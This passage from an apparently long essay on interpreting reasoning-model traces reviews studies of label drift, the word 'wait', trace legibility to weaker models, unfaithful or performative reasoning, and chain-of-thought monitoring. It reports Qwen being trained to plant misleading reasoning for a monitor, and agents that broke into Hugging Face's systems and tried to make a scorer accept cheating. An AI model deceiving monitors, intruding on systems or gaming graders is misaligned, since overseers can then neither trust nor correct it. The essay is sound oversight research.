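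Sun and colleagues found models that drew the box correctly but described tissue paper as a sponge, a tray as a bucket and scissors as a knife. They measured how often this happened in a model that had already learned from written reasoning, testing it on 10,000 requests before and after reinforcement learning. The share of responses with the right box and the wrong label rose from 4.01 to 4.98 percent. Among responses with the right box, the share with the wrong label also rose, from 6.5 to 7.9 percent, so the increase wasn't only due to there being more right boxes. The difference is very unlikely to be chance, but it is small, and most of the mismatches were there before reinforcement learning began.

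Reinforcement learning corrected 539 boxes, and 85 of these (15.8 percent) came with a wrong label. Sun and colleagues compare this with the earlier rate of 6.5 percent and conclude that a disproportionate share of the model's gains came without a correct target. However, the boxes that the model got wrong at first were presumably harder, so we would expect more wrong labels among them whatever the training did.

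The figures are based on the label in the answer, which Sun and colleagues use as a stand-in for the object the trace is about. They didn't check the traces themselves. Even where the trace says "sponge", the word needn't have changed its meaning. Putnam's speaker who points at an elm and says "beech" is using the word in its ordinary sense but has got the tree wrong. The model may likewise have mistaken the tissue paper for a sponge. To conclude that the meaning had changed, we would want to see the model regularly call tissue paper "sponge" and call sponges something else.

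Their remedy is also relevant to the claim that constraining a trace lowers performance. They added a reward for traces that made the correct answer more probable, and another that was high only when such a trace came with a well-placed box. The share of responses with both the right box and the right label rose from 61.4 percent with the usual reward to 63.7 percent with the extra ones on ordinary requests, and from 54.4 to 56.5 percent on unusual requests. But neither reward requires the trace to be in human language, so a private code that led the model to the right answer could also earn them.

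### Where "Wait" came from

The history of the word "wait" is much better documented. The word became several times more frequent while DeepSeek was training R1-Zero, and many people took this as a sign that the model had taught itself to check its work. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word through the training of many open models by comparing successive versions of each model.

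The study first looked at 18 cases in which developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on competition mathematics rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 cases the word stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens. One model went from 10.8 to 91.4 percent accuracy and wrote "wait" only four times in more than two million tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models that had lacked the word began using it after fine-tuning on reasoning traces. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers released every stage of its training, the word was almost absent after the first stage but appeared about four times per thousand tokens after the next, whose data included reasoning traces.

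So "wait" usually comes from text that the model learned from, and under the causal theories that let "Peano" keep its reference, the word can similarly inherit its use from that text. These comparisons between stages don't test the effect of particular training examples, so they show when the model started using the word more clearly than what caused it to.

Reinforcement learning then changed how OLMo-3 used "wait". The word's rate rose from 4.9 to 12.4 per thousand tokens, with a peak of 17.0. The share of capitalized "Wait"s followed by a comma fell from 89 to 38 percent, repetitions such as "Wait, wait" became more common, and sentences that began with the word shrank from about 12 words to 6. Human languages change in similar ways when a word with a full meaning turns into a grammatical marker. Such words often lose some of their meaning too, and Kou and colleagues predicted that "wait"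 would do the same.

To test it, they gave the model the start of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic mistake, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences.

| | After a mistake | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

Their prediction was wrong. Before the training, "wait" was 2.4 times as likely after a mistake as after correct steps, and afterwards it was 2.9 times as likely. The model also wrote it more often when nothing was wrong, so a reader who treats every "wait" as the discovery of an error will be misled more often. But the connection between the word and mistakes became slightly stronger even as the word's form eroded. On a functional account, this is about the best evidence one could have that a word has kept its function, though a measure of drift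 would have recorded only the change in wording.

Reinforcement learning does not always make "wait" more common. It did not when Kou and colleagues applied their own version to the same OLMo-3 base. In another experiment, they first taught a small Qwen model to write the word 7.5 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model no longer wrote it, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0 to 77.6 percent.

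### Can weaker models follow the traces?

If stronger models were developing private languages, weaker models should get less and less out of their traces. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested this with more than 84,000 traces by 12 open reasoning models on mathematics, science and logic questions. They gave the beginning of each trace to two much smaller models, which had to carry on from there. The score for a trace, which they call its transfer utility, is the average accuracy of the small models over all the lengths of beginning that they received:

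transfer utility = average over x of (accuracy given the first x percent of the trace)

A trace scores well if the small models can use it early on. To keep the comparison fair, Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all the large models had solved.

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81 percent, but came eleventh for transfer. OpenReasoning-32B came second for transfer with an accuracy of only 58 percent. Across all the models, accuracy and transfer had a weak negative correlation of −0.39. But transfer didn't simply decline with ability, since Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 shared the next-best accuracy after the two GPT-OSS models and came first and third for transfer.

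Longer traces generally transferred better, with a correlation of 0.68. This may be because brief traces skip steps that a weak model needs but a strong one doesn't. A mathematician's notes may be useless to a beginner for the same reason, even though every symbol has its standard meaning. Long traces might also reveal the answer sooner. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only the part of each trace before the answer first appeared, and the rankings stayed much the same.

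They also asked small models to judge whether traces were correct. On mathematics problems, traces with high transfer utility led to fewer false alarms. On graduate-level science questions, transfer utility made no reliable difference once they controlled for length, presumably because the small models didn't know enough science to check the claims. A weak reader can therefore fail because the trace leaves out steps, relies on facts the reader doesn't have, or uses words in an unfamiliar sense. These scores don't distinguish the last cause from the other two, but the high scores of Kimi K2 Thinking and R1 are hard to reconcile with a private language in those models.

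### How typical is o3?

Some evidence suggests that o3 is not the only model whose traces contain illegible passages. Sullivan and Koller quote a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning from METR's evaluation that includes the line "Ear illusions." They also cite Jose (2025) and Panfilov and colleagues (2026), who found illegible passages in the traces of leading models. Sullivan and Koller's theorems give no reason to expect the problem to be confined to one company's models.

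However, these extracts may not be typical, because people choose to print the odd ones. OpenAI's extracts come from tests of whether a model will deceive its overseers, and from a stage of training that users never see. In the open models that Kou and colleagues and Roytburg and colleagues studied, researchers can read millions of tokens of ordinary, if repetitive, English. o3 is also an old model by now, and outsiders can't count the strange words in the traces of current commercial models because the companies don't publish those traces.

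Severely garbled passages seem to occur in more than one leading model, and probably nobody outside the companies knows how often. We can't assume that "watchers" is typical of reasoning traces in general, or that it ended with o3.

### Why would a model write "overshadows"?

One possible explanation is that the strange words form an efficient private vocabulary. "Watchers" might be a label for everything that could be checking the model's work, for which English has no single word. Models can handle compressed text. *Large language models do not always need readable language*, a 2026 paper cited by Sullivan and Koller, used prompts to turn text into a form that people couldn't read but models could still use with little loss. Jose found that removing illegible passages made models perform considerably worse, so some of these passages contribute to performance. But efficiency is a poor explanation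 of the Llama traces, which became wordier after RLVR. In one of them, the shoes a father buys "are 2 pairs of shoes for each of his 3 children".

The words might instead be accidental by-products that spread only because they happened to occur in correct responses. This would fit "overshadows" and "makes illusions", which seem to contribute nothing. According to Kou and colleagues, a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues found that o3's hard-to-read terms became more frequent during reinforcement learning, which is compatible with either explanation.

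A third idea is that odd words interrupt repetition. After a long stretch of similar text, a model tends to produce more of the same, and an unexpected word might break the pattern and lead it back to the question. The word would then be useful without standing for anything.

The change may also have no reason. If "watchers" works as well as "graders", and nothing in training favours either, the model's usage can drift from one to the other. Such drift would explain why Llama's separate runs had trouble following each other, if that result holds up. It can't fully explain changes in the use of "wait", which two developers' versions of reinforcement learning increased and another eliminated.

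These explanations make different predictions about what would happen if we edited a trace and let the model continue:

| Explanation | Delete the odd word | Replace it with a plain synonym | Replace it with an unrelated odd word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient private vocabulary | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Accidental by-product | No change | No change | No change |
| Context refresh | Worse | Worse | No change |
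| Undirected drift | Worse | No change | Worse |

Jose's deletions are evidence against the by-product explanation for at least some passages, but distinguishing the other three explanations would require the replacements. The results might not match the table neatly, since a model that first adopted "watchers" for no reason could come to depend on the word after using it for long enough. Different explanations may also be right for different words.

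Only two of these explanations give the odd word something to stand for. If "overshadows" is a by-product or a way to refresh the context, it has no new meaning to find. If "watchers" is part of a private vocabulary or the result of undirected drift, it picks out graders and monitors in the model's reasoning. Whether it also *refers* to them depends on how the dispute over Madagascar is resolved, and on whether later passes of the same model count as other speakers.

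## When is it unjustified to read a trace as a coherent chain of thought?

We can be unsure what "watchers" refers to and still make good use of a trace that contains the word, depending on what we want the trace for. A mathematician wants to know whether a proof is right, an engineer may want to know whether the model had noticed it was in a test, and an investigator wants to know why the model did what it did. If a trace is a chain of thoughts that led to the answer, it serves all three purposes. But evidence against that reading can rule out one use without ruling out the others.

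### Three uses of a trace

To check Mia's trace as an argument, we interpret its sentences and see whether the conclusion follows. The interpretation can be ours, even if the model neither understood the words nor used them, just as a proof is still a proof when someone who knows no mathematics copies it out. But the trace's content must be definite enough to check, and its terms must stay coordinated wherever a step relies on their being about the same thing. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. A mathematician can check that proof without knowing how the model found it.

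We might instead read "The food costs 12" as evidence that the model represented the price of the food. This requires a regular connection between the words and the model's activations. The words don't need to have their ordinary meanings, as long as we know which internal states they go with. The connection needs to be stable across traces as well as within them, because if a phrase goes with different internal states in different traces, we can't use one trace to interpret another. Even with a stable connection, the state may not have contributed to the answer.

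We can read the trace as a report of how the model reached 42 only if we know what its words stand for and the trace is faithful. To be faithful, the trace must include everything that decided the answer, and the model must have got its total by adding the two amounts.

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that people want these systems to get the right answer for the right reason so that they can trust them. She also said that nobody knows how AlphaFold, Google's tool for predicting protein structures, arrives at its results, yet it seems to work. Scientists can test a predicted structure without knowing how AlphaFold arrived at it. People most need a trace to be a true report when they have no other way to check the answer, which is also when they are least able to notice that the trace is wrong.

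### Which sentence led to which?

A report of how the model reached its answer should show which steps led to which. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell. (Levy and Elyoseph also worked on State over Tokens.) They had DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller Qwen-3 write traces for 15 GSM8K problems. They then removed one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. By their definition, sentence c led to sentence t if

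M(q, all sentences before t) ≉ M(q, all sentences before t except c)

Here q is the question, M gives the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means the two results differ in meaning. They always left at least one sentence between c and t, because a model writes its most recent sentence again if that sentence is removed.

Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions about which earlier sentence in these traces affected a target sentence. Each question marked four earlier sentences, only one of which changed the target sentence when removed, and showed how the trace would have continued without that sentence. Participants chose correctly 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and none of them got half the questions right. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right only about 40 percent of the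 time.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although the obvious choice is the earlier line that gives the length of a sprint. When the researchers removed the "Hmm" sentence, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find" instead.

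The length of a sprint appears in both the question and the trace, so the model still has it if one statement is deleted. The remark about breaking things down contains no information about James, but it affects what kind of sentence comes next. So the problem justifies the target sentence, while the remark explains why the model wrote it at that point. The deletion test detects the explanatory relation but misses the justification whenever the same fact appears twice. The participants might have done much better if they had been asked which line gives a reason for the target.

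The result is therefore good evidence that people can't work out a trace's causal history by reading it, but poor evidence that they misunderstand its argument. Participants also scored much higher on R1's traces (38 percent) than on Qwen's (21 percent, which is worse than guessing).

### Answers settled before the trace ends

A model can also write as if a question were open when it has in effect chosen its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to predict R1's final answer to a multiple-choice question from the beginning of its trace. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the answer from the model's activations. They also stopped the trace early and made the model answer at once, and they had another language model identify which answer, if any, the text so far indicated.

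On MMLU, whose questions mostly test recall, the first two methods were accurate from the start, well before the reader could find an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing how fast accuracy rose:

mismatch = average of |slope of the probe's accuracy − slope of the reader's accuracy|

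For R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it shrank much less on the harder questions, from 0.435 to 0.227.

On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe predicted R1's eventual answer with more than 90 percent confidence before the trace began. In the trace, R1 nevertheless writes that it needs to recall the term, and then goes through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. That may be too harsh, since a person with a strong hunch can sensibly check the alternatives, and the check can be real even if it doesn't change their answer. But a person who wrote this trace would seem undecided, and the probe's result suggests that R1 wasn't.

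They also looked at places where a trace backtracks, reconsiders or announces a sudden realization. These were about half as common in traces where the probe was confident throughout (2 per hundred steps) as in the others (4.5 per hundred). They therefore tend to accompany real uncertainty, but they also appear regularly when the model seems to have no internal doubt, so a single "wait" is rather weak evidence of a change of mind. In some settings the text changed after the probe did, and in others it changed before.

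Sometimes the trace and the probe's predictions match well. When R1 answered a question about Python 3, the probe first predicted the answer that is correct for Python 2. The difference between the versions came up at step 38 of the trace, and the probe's prediction changed at around the same time.

In the R1 family, the probe could generally predict the answer earlier in larger models. If this continues, stronger models will settle more of their answers before they write anything, at least if the questions don't get harder. The traces could still contain good arguments, just as lawyers often argue well for conclusions they have already reached.

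### What a trace leaves out

Early studies of faithfulness looked for influences on a model's answer that were missing from the trace. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, and explained their choices without mentioning the pattern. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task. The models in both studies wrote out steps because they were prompted to. Chen and colleagues (2025) gave hints to models trained to reason, and found that these models also often used a hint without acknowledging it. According to Boppana and colleagues, Chen's group also found that reinforcement learning made traces more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off.

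In these studies, the researchers knew what was missing from the trace because they had planted it. Ordinary steps that a model performs without writing them down are harder to detect. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models that had to answer immediately. GPT-5.5 solved 99.8 percent of arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 46 percent, and 57 percent when the numbers from 1 to 100 were inserted as filler between the question and the answer.

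They also gave Opus 4.5 a second task to do in secret. It had to multiply two four-digit numbers, but write "N/A" if the product was odd. With filler, it wrote "N/A" for 44.5 percent of the odd products, up from 33.5 percent without it, and its multiplication was no less accurate. Nothing in the text shows that the model checked whether the product was odd. But this check is easy, since a product is odd exactly when both last digits are, and filler made no significant difference on two harder conditions. Filler may not always help by giving the model room to reason about the question. In one experiment with Qwen3-235B, it still helped when the researchers prevented the filler positions from drawing on the question.

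The written steps of a trace can be true even if the model left a step unwritten. If GPT-5.5 had written Mia's trace, it could easily have done the sum before writing "The dog costs 30", and it would still be true that the food costs 12.

Training can do more damage if it rewards a model for misleading its readers. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with the reward

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − P(a base model gives the right answer | trace)

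where a base model is one without this extra training. In one of the strategies it learned, Qwen stated the right answer early, wrote "wait" or "however", and added spurious reasoning that led to a wrong conclusion. The base model followed the text to its end and got the answer wrong, while the trained model went back to the first answer. In English, "wait" normally casts doubt on what came before it. In these traces it marked the part to keep.

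Readers outside the companies often have only a rewritten summary of a model's reasoning. Quanta Magazine reports that two human experts used Codex, another OpenAI model, to produce the summary for OpenAI's unit distance proof. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn that summaries may remove hedging and self-correction and may make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was, though they haven't measured this. A competent rewrite is probably better than the original for checking a proof, but it is the wrong text for learning what the model represented or how it got there.

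### Reasons to read traces anyway

Donald Davidson argued that we can't interpret anyone's words unless we assume that most of what they say is true and reasonable. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Following it, we would read "So the dog costs 42" as a claim about what Mia pays, because that makes the sentence true. This is fine if we only want an argument to check, since we can repair the sentence and check the repaired version. It is riskier as a way to find out what the model represented, because a generous reader can make sense of almost anything.

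Testing an interpretation's predictions helps keep us from reading traces too charitably. If we infer from some traces that a model uses "the dog costs" for a running total, that interpretation should predict what the model writes in other traces. Readings in ordinary English seem to pass such tests fairly often. Boppana and colleagues cite Mayne and colleagues (2026), who found that models' self-explanations help predict their behavior. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. The review could hardly have done this if the words in the reasoning had lost all connection with their usual meanings.

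But the trace has to improve the prediction. In one of Li and colleagues' studies, a language model used traces to correctly sort 22 answers by whether a misleading prompt had changed them. A rule based only on the final answers did equally well.

Another reason to trust traces is that some problems are too long for a model to solve in its activations alone, so the text has to contain the intermediate results. Korbak and colleagues (2025) argue that traces may be unfaithful in simple settings but that models often have to write out their reasoning to solve complex problems. This fits with R1's traces on GPQA-Diamond, where the text did not lag behind the probe. Baherwani and colleagues also acknowledge that filler helps much less than written steps do. The text could still encode the results privately, but English is probably the easiest code for a model trained on human writing.

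Boppana and colleagues suggest a way to judge how charitably to read a trace, using Paul Grice's view that cooperative speakers try to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as their listeners need and no more. Training a model for correct answers rewards relevant and true sentences, since these help it reach the answer. It doesn't similarly reward being clear or brief, or mentioning that the model is already sure. This would explain why traces are usually on topic and seldom blatantly false, yet are very long and leave out early decisions. If so, it is safer to assume that a trace is true than that it is complete.

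### From a trace to a motive

A motive is especially hard to infer from a trace because it is supposed to explain why the model acted, not just what it was considering. For example, METR investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face while taking a test of their hacking skills. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the agents' motive was to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

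To justify reading a transcript as a coherent chain of thought, we first need to know that it is genuine. noze reports that 7 percent of the transcripts examined were spoofed. A fake transcript may show what its author wanted readers to believe, but it doesn't record what an agent thought or did.

We also need to know what the words refer to. "The scorer" would have to refer to the program that marked the test, and to the same program throughout. An investigator could easily mistake what a word refers to. GPT-5, for example, appears to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with safety testing.

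Even a clearly worded trace may fit more than one motive. An agent might write "I need to see how the scorer works" because it only wanted the answers, or because it expected the scorer to reject stolen answers. An agent that only wanted the answers would have no reason to continue once it had them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheating. Even without the traces, this behavior fits the second motive much better. It doesn't show that understanding the scorer was their ultimate aim, since they may have wanted to understand it only in order to pass.

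The most direct test would be to change the supposed reason, by telling the agents that the scorer accepted any correct answer, however they had obtained it, and seeing whether they stopped. The investigators couldn't try this on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. They also had to rely on other OpenAI models to read many of the transcripts. In at least one case, a summary didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively, so the investigators had to check the summaries as well as the traces.

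### Stating which links the evidence supports

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about a trace should publish a short "licensing statement" with it. This names the property claimed and says whether the evidence comes from activations, a raw trace, a summary or an explanation written for users. It then goes through the links that the claim depends on:

model → trace → output → monitor

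A monitor is a person or program that checks the trace or the answer for something specific, such as a mistake. Whoever makes a claim states, for each link, whether they have tested that link and, if so, whether the tests supported it. A conclusion is justified if the evidence supports every link it needs. If some of those links are only assumed, the conclusion is justified only on the condition that they hold. If a test failed to support even one of them, the conclusion is unjustified, although the link may still exist, because the test may have been inconclusive.

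Two studies in the paper show how evidence for one link can fail to support another. In the first, models looked for security flaws in code. Li and colleagues found a direction in one model's activations that correlated with identifying a flaw, and removed the variation along it. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which is some evidence that the step it wrote down mattered to the answer. But when a jury of three language models judged the same model's analyses, it rated only 42 percent of them correctly, even though it could see the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer. It would have scored 53 percent by calling every analysis correct. In one case it accepted a coherent-sounding but false claim that null characters inside a string would cause an overflow, when the functions in question all stop at the first null character.

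In the second study, the misleading prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong answer. The monitor classified all 22 answers correctly. In a slightly larger set, 73 percent of the traces mentioned the professor's opinion, but seven attempts to locate its influence inside the model failed. Li and colleagues imagine a university that wants to use these results to audit an AI tutor. The evidence would justify using the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but it would not justify showing students the trace as an account of how the tutor reached its answer.

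For traces like Mia's, the chain lacks a link from the text to its content. Li and colleagues call a step faithful if its content reflects the computation that produces the output, which assumes that the step has a content and that we know what it is. An auditor could complete the statement for Mia's trace without noticing that "the dog costs" can't stand for the same amount throughout. We could add the missing link by having the auditor say which interpretation she is using and whether anyone has tested it. The tests with altered carries and hidden sums already give this link some support for numbers. It is usually reasonable to assume the link for "dog" or "food", but someone should test it for "the second approach" or "the dog costs".

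### Tests for a single trace

The table lists conditions that make it unjustified to read a trace as a coherent chain of thought, and what we can still do with the trace if a test detects one of them.

| What defeats the ordinary reading | How to test for it | The reading that survives |
|---|---|---|
| A term changes what it stands for where a step needs it to stay the same | Try each constant interpretation on every sentence, then ask a question that reuses the term | Single sentences, or a repaired argument |
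| The trace helps without describing the problem | Substitute traces from other problems and see whether accuracy falls | An aid to computation |
| A word has drifted from its ordinary use | Propose a meaning from some traces and use it to predict others | A reading with a glossary, if the new use is regular |
| The model settled on its answer early | Force an answer after each sentence | An argument for the answer |
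| The trace omits a decisive influence | Change the suspected influence and nothing else | An argument, or a partial report |
| The reader has guessed the wrong dependencies | Delete an earlier sentence and regenerate the later one | What the sentences say, and the logic that connects them |
| Training rewarded misleading text | Examine the reward, and see whether other models reach the same answer from the trace | Only what we can check independently |
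| The published text is a summary | Compare it with the raw trace | An argument, whoever wrote it |

Mia's trace fails the first test, because no single amount is both 30 and 42, so we shouldn't accept it as an argument as written. If we write "the grooming costs" in the first sentence and "Mia pays" in the last, we get a good argument that answers the question, whatever happened inside the model.

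To find out what happened inside the model, we would have to run it again. We could start by forcing it to answer after each sentence. If it output 30 after the first sentence and 42 after the second, the trace would probably have followed the steps of the addition, and we could treat it as a rough report in which "the dog costs" labels the running total. If the model output 42 before writing any of the trace, it wouldn't have used the trace to reach the answer, although it might still have added the same two prices.

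The model might also have copied the answer from a note in the prompt, as in the earlier version of the example. To test this, we could change the answer in the note to 45 and leave the prices alone. If the model still wrote that the dog costs 30 and the food costs 12, and then answered 45, we would know that the answer came from the note.
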